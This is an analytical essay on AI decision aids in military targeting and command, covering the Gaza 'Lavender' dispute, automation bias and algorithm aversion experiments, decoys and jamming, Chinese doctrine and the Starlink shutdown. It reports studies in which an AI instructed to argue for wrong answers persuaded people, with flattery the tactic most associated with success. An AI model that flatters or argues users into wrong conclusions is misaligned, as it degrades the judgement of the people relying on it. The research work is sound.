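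The officers were also under pressure to approve targets. "They were always pressuring us, to provide more targets," one said in the testimony that Ynet summarised. In 2021 the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit had published a book, under a pen name, that described people as a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets.

The Israeli military rejects this account in *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), published by The Guardian. It says that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the military may attack, and that military directives require analysts to examine every target independently.

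*NAZA*, a documentary that Abraham directed with Rachel Szor, renewed the dispute in September 2026. It draws on accounts from 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). The military replied that AI has never independently selected targets and that the film's witnesses usually knew only the early stages, Ben Kimon reports in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (2026).

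In i24NEWS's *IDF: 'NAZA' documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026), a military official who had not seen the whole film described a seven-stage targeting process. Analysts gather intelligence, and a separate intelligence officer verifies it and decides whether to designate the target. Planners choose the weapon and timing, lawyers review the plan, and a commander weighs the military advantage against the expected harm to civilians. Staff then check fresh surveillance before the strike, and another unit assesses the results.

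The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* notes that Abraham's own 2024 report described strikes as still subject to a collateral damage check. So even on his account, the process from listing a target to bombing it took longer than 20 seconds. The 20-second figure is also one officer's description of his own habits rather than an average.

But the military's statements describe what the rules require, whereas Abraham's sources describe what people did, and a 20-second check can formally count as examining a target. Of the seven stages, the second is chiefly meant to establish whether the intelligence on a man is right, and most of the later ones are about how and when to strike. If the officer at the second stage spent 20 seconds on the intelligence and missed an error, a careful choice of bomb wouldn't correct it. A lawyer or a drone operator might,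 but only by checking again who the man was.

Records of how long each reviewer spent and how many targets each refused could settle much of this, but the military has not released them. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the systems. RUSI nevertheless thinks the evidence suggests that the tools served speed more than accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

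The two sides are closer than they seem on the importance of time. The military acknowledged in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* that more mistakes can happen when people have less time to understand the battlefield. Its example was the June 2024 rescue of the hostage Noa Argamani, when the rescuers' vehicle got stuck and commanders had minutes to save them. Those commanders had to hurry, but an analyst reviewing a man who sleeps at the same address every night can usually take longer.

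In a fiercely critical essay, *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that careful approvals would not have been enough. Approving strikes one at a time reveals little about their total effect, and the military reported attacking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days. He is right that someone reviewing a single file cannot decide how much bombing a war needs, a judgement that belongs to senior commanders and the government.

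### Would a tired officer do any better?

The strongest objection to requiring human approval is that people are not very good at informed judgement either. An officer reviewing her 200th file at four in the morning may be slower than the software and wrong more often. If so, insisting on her approval could lead to more deaths.

Good evidence supports the objection. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, that compared people's judgements with those of formulas. The formulas did better in 63, the two were about equal in 65, and people did better in eight. A big reason is that people often reach different conclusions about the same case on different days. In one study, simple statistical models of how 29 clinicians made diagnoses were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians themselves. Formulas also do better when a task is so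 predictable that lapses of attention cause most of the errors, and fatigue should hurt people most on such tasks.

A reviewer can be less accurate than the software and still improve the result. Suppose the software marks 1,000 trucks as launchers and 900 of them are. A tired officer misjudges 15% of the launchers and 15% of the other trucks, and her mistakes are unrelated to the software's. She rejects 85 of the 100 wrong targets, but also 135 of the 900 right ones. That leaves 765 launchers and 15 other trucks, so the share of wrong strikes falls from 10% to under 2%.

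Whether the review is worthwhile depends on H, the number of right strikes that one wrong strike cancels out. If H is 9, the original list is worth 900 − 9 × 100 = 0 and the reviewed list is worth 765 − 9 × 15 = 630. If H is 1, the original list is worth 800 and the reviewed list 750, so the headquarters would do better without the review. The gain from review also shrinks if the reviewer repeats the software's mistakes, as often happens when a second check uses the same image.

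The studies that favour formulas also leave out the enemy. Kahneman and Klein say that a formula needs a reliable measure of success, a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. Enemy soldiers change the conditions when they disguise launchers as lorries, whereas patients don't usually disguise their symptoms to defeat a diagnosis. Kahneman and Klein agree that algorithms need human supervisors to notice such changes, even though supervisors tend to become less alert.

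Better prediction also doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. People are inconsistent about that too, and a tired commander may accept a danger to civilians that he would have refused when rested. The best remedy is to set firm limits while he is rested, let software enforce them, and send him the cases that don't fit. The objection may well be right for recognising familiar equipment in clear images, and armies should test whether reviewers improve the results. It is much weaker for strikes on people in their homes, where mistakes do grave harm and there is usually time to wait for a rested officer.

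### Skills that fade

Human supervision works only if the supervisors can still do the job. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that officers who keep deferring to AI will gradually lose the intuition that command depends on, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that they may lose the ability to make complex assessments on their own. Neither pair measured this in a military staff. The worry is still plausible, because intuition takes practice and feedback to develop, and an officer who only approves finished plans gets little practice at making them.

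The risk is probably greater for officers who never learn the skill than for those who let it fade. At Fort Polk, the section chiefs caught invented control measures and wrong travel times in the AI's drafts. Years of writing their own orders had presumably taught them what a sound one looked like. A lieutenant who starts his career with the software may have no such standard to check its drafts against.

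A headquarters can't practise everything, and some skills aren't worth keeping at full strength. It could still plan every fifth exercise without AI and compare the results with those of earlier years. The comparison would show whether the staff were getting worse at planning without AI, and the exercises would prepare them for software failures.

AI could also give officers more practice than they get now. Klein's fire commanders built their intuition from both real and simulated fires. A simulator can present a lieutenant with 50 suspicious trucks in an afternoon and show after each one whether it was a launcher, feedback that officers seldom get in war.

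## How decision aids change what people decide

An officer can misuse a decision aid by trusting it too much or too little. Automation bias includes following the machine's advice against the evidence and missing something the machine did not flag. Algorithm aversion is rejecting the machine's advice when it is right. If software labels a drilling truck as a rocket launcher and an analyst approves the strike although she can see the drill, she shows automation bias. She shows algorithm aversion if the software labels the truck correctly and she orders the strike anyway.

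Teaching officers to doubt the software should reduce automation bias but may make algorithm aversion worse, so an army needs to know which mistake its officers tend to make.

### The cruiser and the airliner

In July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite this as a case of algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement. The ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending.

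The example doesn't fit perfectly, because people who misread a display under stress haven't necessarily decided to distrust it. A clearer display might have helped this crew more than greater trust in computers. Still, the ship had the right data, and leaving the decision to people did not protect the airliner.

### Which mistake costs more

How a decision aid changes what people decide depends on how good the aid is. Suppose an officer must judge whether each of 1,000 trucks is a launcher, and would get 800 right on her own. The software gets 900 right, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers. Their answers differ on 260 trucks, and the software is right about 180 of those.

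If she accepts half of the software's good corrections and a tenth of its bad ones, she gets 882 answers right. She loses 90 answers by rejecting good advice and only eight by accepting bad advice. But the enemy could then build decoys that cut the software's accuracy to 50%.

| How she treats advice that contradicts her | Right answers if the software is 90% accurate | Right answers if it is 50% accurate |
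|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 80% | 80% |
| Accepts half of the good advice and a tenth of the bad | 88% | 81% |
| Accepts nine-tenths of the good advice and six-tenths of the bad | 91% | 65% |
| Always accepts it | 90% | 50% |

An officer who trusts the software does slightly better than a sceptical one while it works well, and much worse once it stops working. In these figures, a missed launcher and a strike on a drilling crew count as equally bad, though they seldom are.

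### The West Point experiment

To study how future officers handle such advice, Kahn and colleagues surveyed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same exercise in 2022. The civilians were all aged 25 or under and had some university education.

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or change it.

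The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested and trained for these conditions or as still undergoing testing.

Kahn and colleagues focused on the five easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of rounds, and civilians did so in 9.0%. Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of rounds.

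These percentages seem to cover every easy round with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. The AI gave advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, so 236 cadets doing five easy rounds each should have received it about 524 times. The 3.9% is a share of 516 rounds, close to that total. When the AI was wrong, its advice misled cadets in 8.3% of rounds and civilians in 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

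The 45% figure is much less reliable. The study counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer, so a cadet who was already right, received correct advice and kept her answer apparently counted as rejecting it. About half of the 516 rounds, or 258, should have contained correct advice, and the study counts 229 rejections, which would be a rate of nearly nine in ten. The cadets had scored 77% in practice, so in many of these "rejections" the cadet and the AI probably agreed.

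Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer. They still conclude that both groups were more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias, a stronger claim than the measure supports.

### Did training make the difference?

The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is a more solid result, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training helped, including its courses on AI, though they acknowledge that they can't prove it. The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) omits that caveat and presents the effect of training as a finding.

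The cadets may also have been better at recognising aircraft. The civilians scored 52% in practice, close to chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick with their answers. But the gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, which counts against this explanation. They also adjusted for people's knowledge and experience of AI and found that it had no detectable effect of its own, which weakens the case that lessons about AI protected the cadets. Military discipline, the way West Point selects its students or three more years of public exposure to chatbots could also have played a part.

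The cadets also treated the AI much like a human adviser, changing their answers in 6.5% of rounds with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice. The results may therefore reflect how cadets take advice in general more than any special attitude to machines.

The participants were cadets rather than commanders, and their mistakes put no lives at risk. They spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey and earned at most a tiny bonus on their course mark. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

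The experiment also could not test errors of omission, in which people miss something that the AI failed to mention, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. In a headquarters, these errors may be the more common of the two kinds of automation bias.

### Israeli soldiers and a replica targeting system

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a detailed replica of an AI decision support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the project plan in the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants would judge simulated targets using intelligence from either an AI or human analysts. The plan left open whether they would defer to the AI because it seemed objective,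 or hold back because nobody clearly answers for its mistakes.

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports on a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system, especially when the strike would do a lot of harm to civilians. More detailed information eliminated the gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. His summary doesn't give the size of the gap, so it's hard to say how much it would matter in a real headquarters.

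This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to a computer, but weaker evidence that they judge its recommendations well. If participants approved 90% of the strikes that human analysts recommended and 80% of those that the AI recommended, but only 70% of the strikes in each group were justified, they would be more cautious about the AI and still approve too many of its targets. A lower approval rate for the AI also doesn't prove algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because some of the strikes they rejected may have been unjustified.

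The effect of the extra detail is ambiguous for the same reason. The study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports that features explaining the AI's output led to more thoughtful evaluations. The detail improved participants' decisions if it helped them tell good recommendations from bad ones, but if it only made the recommendations feel more familiar, they may have approved more strikes, both good and bad.

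Caution about each target also doesn't guarantee fewer strikes. Shereshevsky contrasts a traditional process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. If officers approved 90% of the first list and only half of the second, they would approve 90 targets from the traditional process and about 9,000 from the AI system.

### What senior officers say they would trust

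The soldiers' sensitivity to civilian harm fits with what senior American officers said in a survey. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes the October 2023 survey, in which officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges rated fictional AI technologies used in a large war. Each officer saw nine, with features that varied at random, such as purpose, precision, degree of human control, civilian deaths and soldiers saved. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters on its own.

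On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 under full autonomy. Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, with trust falling by 0.31 from the fewest deaths to the most. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference, which is surprising because officials often justify military AI by pointing to rivals.

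Lushenko measured officers' stated trust but did not test how they act on a recommendation. Officers also learned from the survey how many civilians had died and how much the technology had helped the mission, which no commander knows when deciding whether to use it. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the survey described new equipment for the Army rather than software advising a general in a crisis.

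One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." An officer who acted on that view would reject a lot of good advice if the AI became very good. But most of the answers were more discriminating, and gave little sign that these officers would follow whatever machine the Army gave them.

### People who accept a chatbot's answer unchecked

The results of civilian experiments with chatbots look much worse. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, using an adapted version of a test whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten.

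Shaw and Nave let participants consult an AI chatbot that had been secretly set up to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. Participants consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that people accepted its wrong answers 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting the machine's answer with little scrutiny instead of working out one's own.

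Such reliance can be reasonable. If the gain of 25 points when the chatbot was right and the loss of 15 when it was wrong held generally, using it would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, the average gain would be 21 points. The more worrying result for a headquarters is that using the chatbot made people more confident even when it had misled them, because an officer who feels sure has less reason to ask for a second drone pass.

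In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 hard two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the earlier conversations, the AI had always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others.

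When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the AI that was consistently wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the reliable one did no better, because participants had no way to tell them apart. The questions were hard (a separate group of students averaged 47% on them), so few people knew enough to notice when the AI was wrong.

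AI advice can also discourage people from admitting that they are unsure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this happens even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. In targeting, "I don't know" is often the best answer because it leads to another look at the possible target.

### Why the results differ

In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, people trusted AI advisers more than human ones, by 83% to 65%. The Israeli soldiers trusted human advisers more. The most obvious difference is the stakes, since someone who gets a probability puzzle wrong loses very little, while a soldier who approves a strike may kill a family. Within the Israeli study, too, distrust of the AI grew with the expected harm. A faulty chatbot still lowered people's accuracy when Shaw and Nave paid them for right answers and told them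 how they had done, but a small payment does not put people under the same pressure as responsibility for a death.

People also find it easier to resist bad advice when they can check it themselves. The cadets could compare the wing tips with a guide. An officer with a list of names from an intelligence database may be more like Jones's participants, since she can read the software's conclusion but has no independent way of knowing who the people on the list are.

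Workload probably matters too, though the evidence is thin. Shaw and Nave put some participants under time pressure and found that these participants still did better with a good chatbot and worse with a faulty one, but the experiment did not resemble a 12-hour shift with a growing queue.

With repeated use, people may become less likely to catch a reliable tool's mistakes. If software is right 99% of the time, an officer has an 82% chance of seeing no mistakes in her first 20 cases, and may reasonably start checking less. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments which found that people made more automation bias errors with a tool that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

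People can also trust software too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err, even when the algorithm performs better than they do. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that people trusted the AI at first and lost trust only when they saw that it was wrong. The same officer might trust the software too much for a month, see it mistake a bus for a launcher, and then ignore it when it correctly identifies a school.

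A track record also has to come from the same task, so a tool's success at summarising documents is not a reason to trust it to choose targets. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reports that an official at the AI company Anthropic worried that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists, and that it didn't know how the military was using the model.

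Finally, an officer may doubt the software and approve its targets anyway because she is under orders to do so. Her quick approvals are then little evidence of whether she trusts it. This could reconcile the caution of the Israeli soldiers with the reports of 20-second reviews in Gaza. In an article published by Georgia Tech (2026), Lindsay argues that lax Israeli rules of engagement probably explain more of the excessive civilian deaths there than automation bias does. Kahn and colleagues doubt early reports of such short reviews, but they also point to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders chose to accept.

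Training an officer to question the software won't help much against pressure from superiors. A former senior military official told Defense One that after about two weeks of any conflict, staffs have worked through their target lists and commanders demand more targets.

### Which remedies have evidence

Feedback is the best-supported way to reduce uncritical acceptance of AI advice. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people learned which AI to trust only when they found out the right answers. Shaw and Nave's results suggest that feedback and payment together can reduce uncritical acceptance but not eliminate it.

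War rarely provides such feedback, so a headquarters would have to create it. One way is to mix old cases with known answers into the review queue, making sure none of them can be sent to a weapon. If one case in 20 were a test, an officer reviewing 200 cases in a shift would reliably find out in ten of them whether she and the software were right. Some test cases should include a launcher that the software missed, or the tests would measure only how she handles its suggestions.

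Telling people how thoroughly a tool has been tested also changes what they do, at least if they have some training. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one still undergoing testing, while the description made little difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, but they assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. Relying on such labels would help the cadets only if the labels on real software were accurate and applied to the conditions they were facing.

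The evidence on explanations is mixed. They closed the trust gap in the Israeli study, and *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that they can also stop people from trusting a tool too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of automation bias research that found that the best designs get people to check the advice independently, and that overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

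An explanation is probably most useful when checking it is quicker than redoing the task. If the software outlines the parts of a vehicle it has classified as launch rails, an analyst can see at once whether they are really a drill. But if it writes that the vehicle's "pattern of activity is consistent with a launcher", she has almost nothing to check.

A chatbot that argues for its recommendation may be worse than a plain label. Jones and colleagues found that conversations with an AI were much more persuasive than simply stating its answer. The AI generally had little advantage when it argued for the truth, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. Such persuasion makes people follow the advice more often without improving it. For targeting, a short label with a link to the original image seems safer than an assistant that can talk an officer out of her doubts.

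Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's is sensible, and Talbert's proposal to hide confidence scores at first is a version of this. None of these experiments shows how well it works. The cadets and Jones's participants all answered before receiving advice, and neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice first. But Jones's results suggest that committing first isn't enough protection, since a consistently wrong AI still changed many people's minds.

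The West Point results on training are encouraging but only suggestive. A better test would train a random half of a few hundred serving officers, then give all of them the same long shift of cases. The software would need to be right most of the time, as real software is, but sometimes miss a target altogether. If the trained officers caught more of the software's mistakes without rejecting more of its good advice, the case for training would be much stronger.

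Armies could learn a lot from watching how their own staffs use these tools. Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI affects its users or taking steps to keep them mentally sharp. A former senior official who had worked on deploying AI in combat thought this might be due to the rush to get the models into use.

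## Deciding when the enemy attacks information and communications

In war, the enemy tries to control when a commander gets wrong advice, as researchers did in the experiments with cadets and chatbots. The enemy also tries to cut the links that carry advice and orders. Soldiers use the term "contested environment" for conditions in which the enemy disrupts communications, deceives sensors, and attacks data and headquarters.

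### How an enemy attacks each step

In the example of the truck under the trees, the enemy can disrupt the find step by hiding the real launcher and parking a plywood decoy in the open. If the staff spot the real launcher anyway, the enemy can jam the drone's video link so that they lose track of it. In the target step, the enemy can break into a database and change a coordinate. They can also hit the headquarters, or the data centre that runs its software, so that nobody can approve the strike. Jamming can also keep the order from reaching the crew, and interference with satellite navigation can make the weapon miss. Afterwards, the staff may see a convincing fire beside the decoy and believe they have destroyed a launcher.

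Even a short delay in reporting can make a moving target much harder to find. A launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour can be two kilometres away after three minutes, which leaves the staff a circle of about 13 square kilometres to search. If jamming holds up the report for 15 minutes, the search area is 25 times larger, at 314 square kilometres, because it grows with the square of the delay.

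False data is harder to cope with than missing data because the staff will notice a blank screen at once, while a map with one wrong coordinate looks normal.

Rushing, Hersch and Xu (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare*, sort attacks on people's judgement by how long the effects last. Acute effects, such as hesitation or a wrong decision, appear within minutes to days. Chronic effects build up over weeks to years and change what people trust. The paper illustrates the framework with an invented case and reports no measurements, but the distinction is useful for decision aids. In the earlier example of 1,000 trucks, an officer who ignored a good tool scored 11 percentage points lower than one who mostly trusted it. If an officer starts ignoring the tool because of a few embarrassing decoys, she keeps losing those points after the enemy has run out of decoys.

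### When speed helps the enemy

Suppose an artillery battery always fires back within two minutes of the first incoming shell. An enemy who has noticed this can fire one old gun from an empty field, wait for the reply, and use it to locate and shell the battery.

An enemy can use decoys to exploit a fast cycle in much the same way. Suppose an area holds 10 real launchers and 40 decoys, and the software flags 9 of the launchers and 20 of the decoys. A headquarters that strikes everything on the list at once needs 29 missiles to destroy 9 launchers. A slower headquarters spends ten minutes rechecking each target. It rejects 16 of the 20 decoys, but two launchers drive off in the meantime, so it destroys 7 launchers with 11 missiles.

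The faster headquarters does better when missiles are plentiful. If each headquarters has only 15, the faster one uses up too many on decoys and runs out after hitting four or five launchers, while the slower one still hits all seven. An enemy with cheap decoys therefore wants his opponent to decide quickly.

Boyd wanted his side to act irregularly as well as quickly. A force can do both, but the easiest way to be fast is to follow a routine, and routines are predictable. Software that applies one threshold to every case is more regular than a group of officers. Discussing the alarm thresholds that testers set for AI systems, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) say in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that any mapped decision boundary should be "protected from being learned".

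Keeping a firing threshold secret only helps for a while, because an enemy can learn it by testing. If he shows ten kinds of decoy and only three draw fire, he has learned something about the rule. A headquarters can make this harder by requiring confirmation from a second kind of sensor before it fires, and by varying when it responds and with what, though it shouldn't vary the rules that protect civilians.

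An error also affects more decisions when a staff decides faster. The number affected is roughly the rate of decisions times the time it takes to notice the error. If a corrupted map update goes unnoticed for three hours, a staff that makes 10 decisions an hour will base 30 on it, and a staff that makes 100 will base 300 on it. To limit the number to 30, the faster staff has to find the error within 18 minutes.

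Several AI programs working together can make the error harder to find. Richard and colleagues warn that an error can seem more credible with each program that relays it. For instance, one program may report a "possible launcher", a second may summarise this as a "launcher", and a third may count the report and the summary as two sources. Whether an error grows or fades depends more on how the programs are connected than on the error itself.

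### Chinese plans to paralyse a command

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), treats disrupting command as central to war. Its concept of system destruction warfare calls for paralysing an opponent by striking communication networks, sensors and command systems. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reports that the Pentagon thinks this is probably China's main theory of how to fight.

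*Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025) traces part of the idea to the 1990s, when Chinese officers studied the Gulf War and NATO's air campaign over Kosovo. They saw how much networks helped American forces and how much those forces would lose without them. The PLA worked on cyber and electronic warfare while building its own communications around buried fibre-optic cable, supplemented by satellites and short-wave radio. In April 2024 it set up a Cyberspace Force, which probably oversees offensive cyber operations, and an Information Support Force, which probably looks after the networks Chinese commanders use.

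Probasco and colleagues looked for signs of this thinking in what the PLA is trying to buy. They collected more than 9,000 of its public requests related to AI from 2023 and 2024. Some were for tools to detect and interfere with satellite communications, a library of jamming algorithms, and algorithms to withstand an enemy's jamming. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The requests are good evidence of what the PLA wants but weak evidence of what it has, because many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and the documents don't show which projects worked.

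The PLA also wants AI to help its own commanders, partly because its leaders don't fully trust them. Since 2015 the leaders have complained of the "five incapables", meaning that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. China has little recent combat experience, and FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) describes AI wargames and planning tools as a substitute for it. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* says a full "command brain" is still a long way off and lists a lack of trustworthy data among the obstacles.

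Chinese officers have noticed some of the dangers. Kania cites an article in the military's newspaper, PLA Daily, about a "cocoon" effect, in which algorithms show a commander more and more of the same kind of information. Such a commander would presumably be easier to deceive, because an enemy would only have to imitate the information the algorithms already select.

PLA Daily also insists that a person must make the final decision. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, counted 45 articles that said so in 2018 and 153 in 2025. The count rose 3.4-fold, but the number of articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, so most of the rise reflects the growth in coverage. The counts come from keyword searches of an official newspaper, so they are evidence of what the PLA is willing to print rather than of what its officers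 believe.

Lim's main argument is that Xi Jinping's purges may make officers afraid to report honestly. By early 2026, the purges had left only two of the seven members of the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear may report that his unit is ready when it isn't, and planning software will then use the false report as fact. The PLA would then be corrupting its own data even without an enemy attack. Lim found many articles about data quality and AI, but none that connected bad data to fear of the purges.

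This weakness is of limited use to an opponent because, as Lim points out, it mainly affects software that relies on reports from people, such as planning and logistics tools. Software that looks for ships in satellite images can work well even if every readiness report is false.

### What happened when Russian units lost Starlink

The war in Ukraine offers better evidence about lost communications than any exercise. Both armies jam radio continuously and interfere with navigation almost everywhere, but some part of the spectrum is always available, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Dynamic Support Relationships Modern Combined Arms Operations*. The usual problem for most units is therefore an intermittent link.

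Ukraine has used battlefield software throughout the war. The volunteer group Aerorozvidka began developing the Delta system in 2016, the defence ministry took it over in 2023, and the whole defence sector adopted it in August 2024. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* describes Delta as software that gathers and analyses data, gives an overall picture of the battlefield and supports decisions. Delta's spread suggests that such software can be worth having under heavy jamming, but adoption alone doesn't show how well staffs decide when the software is unavailable.

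Much of Ukraine's military communication runs through Starlink, the satellite service of the American company SpaceX, because Russian strikes badly damaged networks on the ground. Small Wars Journal (2026) calls such access governed rather than guaranteed, since the company can change who gets it. Russian forces had been using thousands of smuggled and stolen terminals to fly drones and to connect front-line troops with distant headquarters. In February 2026, SpaceX shut these terminals off at Ukraine's request, and at about the same time the Kremlin cut its own troops' access to the messaging app Telegram, according to CEPA's *Sound of Silence*.

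Russian company commanders had been using live drone video to correct their troops' movements and fire. Ukrinform's *Russia Scrambles to Restore Connectivity as Starlink Restrictions Disrupt Battlefield C2* reports that the commanders lost those feeds, that assaults stalled in some sectors and that some units allegedly fired on their own side. Headquarters lost track of their assault groups. Within weeks, Ukrainian forces advanced ten to twelve kilometres in each of two thrusts in the south. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, attributes these advances mainly to Russian problems with command and communications.

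This is strong evidence that losing a link can hurt an army that relies on it routinely, but it's hard to say how much of the Ukrainian advance the loss explains. Reports of the new Ukrainian operations began shortly before the shutdown, and the Russians lost Telegram as well as Starlink. Much of the reporting also comes from Ukraine or its supporters. Colonel Ants Kiviselg, the head of Estonia's military intelligence, gave a more careful account in remarks quoted by the newsletter Trench Art, saying that the shutdown had disrupted Russian command and fire orders but that the chain of command had not collapsed.

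The Ukrainians depend on the same company. In Newswav's *Musk blocking Russia's drones from using Starlink*, a Ukrainian interviewee named Biletski expected the Russians to recover part of their efficiency by other means within a month or two. He added that Ukraine would be back on the Russians' level if it lost Starlink too.

### Mission command by people

The older answer to a lost link is mission command, in which the commander states the purpose and limits of a task and leaves subordinates to decide how to do it. The Prussian army developed the idea about 150 years ago, and NATO has adopted it as its philosophy of command. Early in the full-scale war, Ukraine's forces had to carry out hundreds of missions along a front of more than 1,000 kilometres. *How Ukraine's War is Reshaping C4ISR for the Modern Battlefield* (Bondar, 2025) reports that Ukraine's leaders gave small units and junior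 officers wide authority to decide, which let them respond quickly to Russian advances.

Suppose a general tells a battalion commander to keep the enemy off a bridge until Friday without blowing it up, because the division needs it for a counterattack. If the radios fail and the enemy starts crossing by boat a kilometre upstream, she can move troops there without asking. If her order had been only to "hold the east end of the bridge", she would have had to guess whether to move them.

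To work like this, the general has to explain the purpose in advance, and the battalion needs enough fuel and ammunition to act alone. The two officers must also have trained together long enough to trust and predict each other. An army can't create that trust on the day the radios fail. A general who has spent years correcting his battalions over live video may have subordinates who have never made such a decision.

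Mission command can fail even when everyone is competent. For example, a general may decide to let the enemy cross a river upstream so that he can trap them on the near bank. A battalion commander who has lost contact and doesn't know the plan would spoil the trap by stopping them. Several units acting on their own can also run into one another or use up the same reserve. Mission command works best when local events matter more than events elsewhere, and when the purpose doesn't change before communications are restored.

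### Machines with preset limits

The newer approach is to let a machine continue operating within limits that a person set beforehand. Somebody must write those limits in a form the machine can apply, test the machine in the relevant conditions, and specify what it should do in situations outside those limits. A supply vehicle that loses its link might continue along an approved road, wait, or return to base. The machine won't panic or tire, but it may apply a limit literally when a soldier would see that the limit no longer makes sense. If a hundred vehicles run the same software, a deception that fools one may fool them all, whereas a hundred lieutenants would make different mistakes.

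Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to combine the two answers. For years, the debate about autonomous weapons has centred on "meaningful human control", under which a person watches the system and has the time and means to intervene. Hepworth and colleagues object that this requires a communications link, which the enemy can attack, and that constant supervision gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful. They propose that the commander give a machine an intent and limits, much as she would a junior officer, and remain responsible for the result. They argue that armies already assign responsibility this way.

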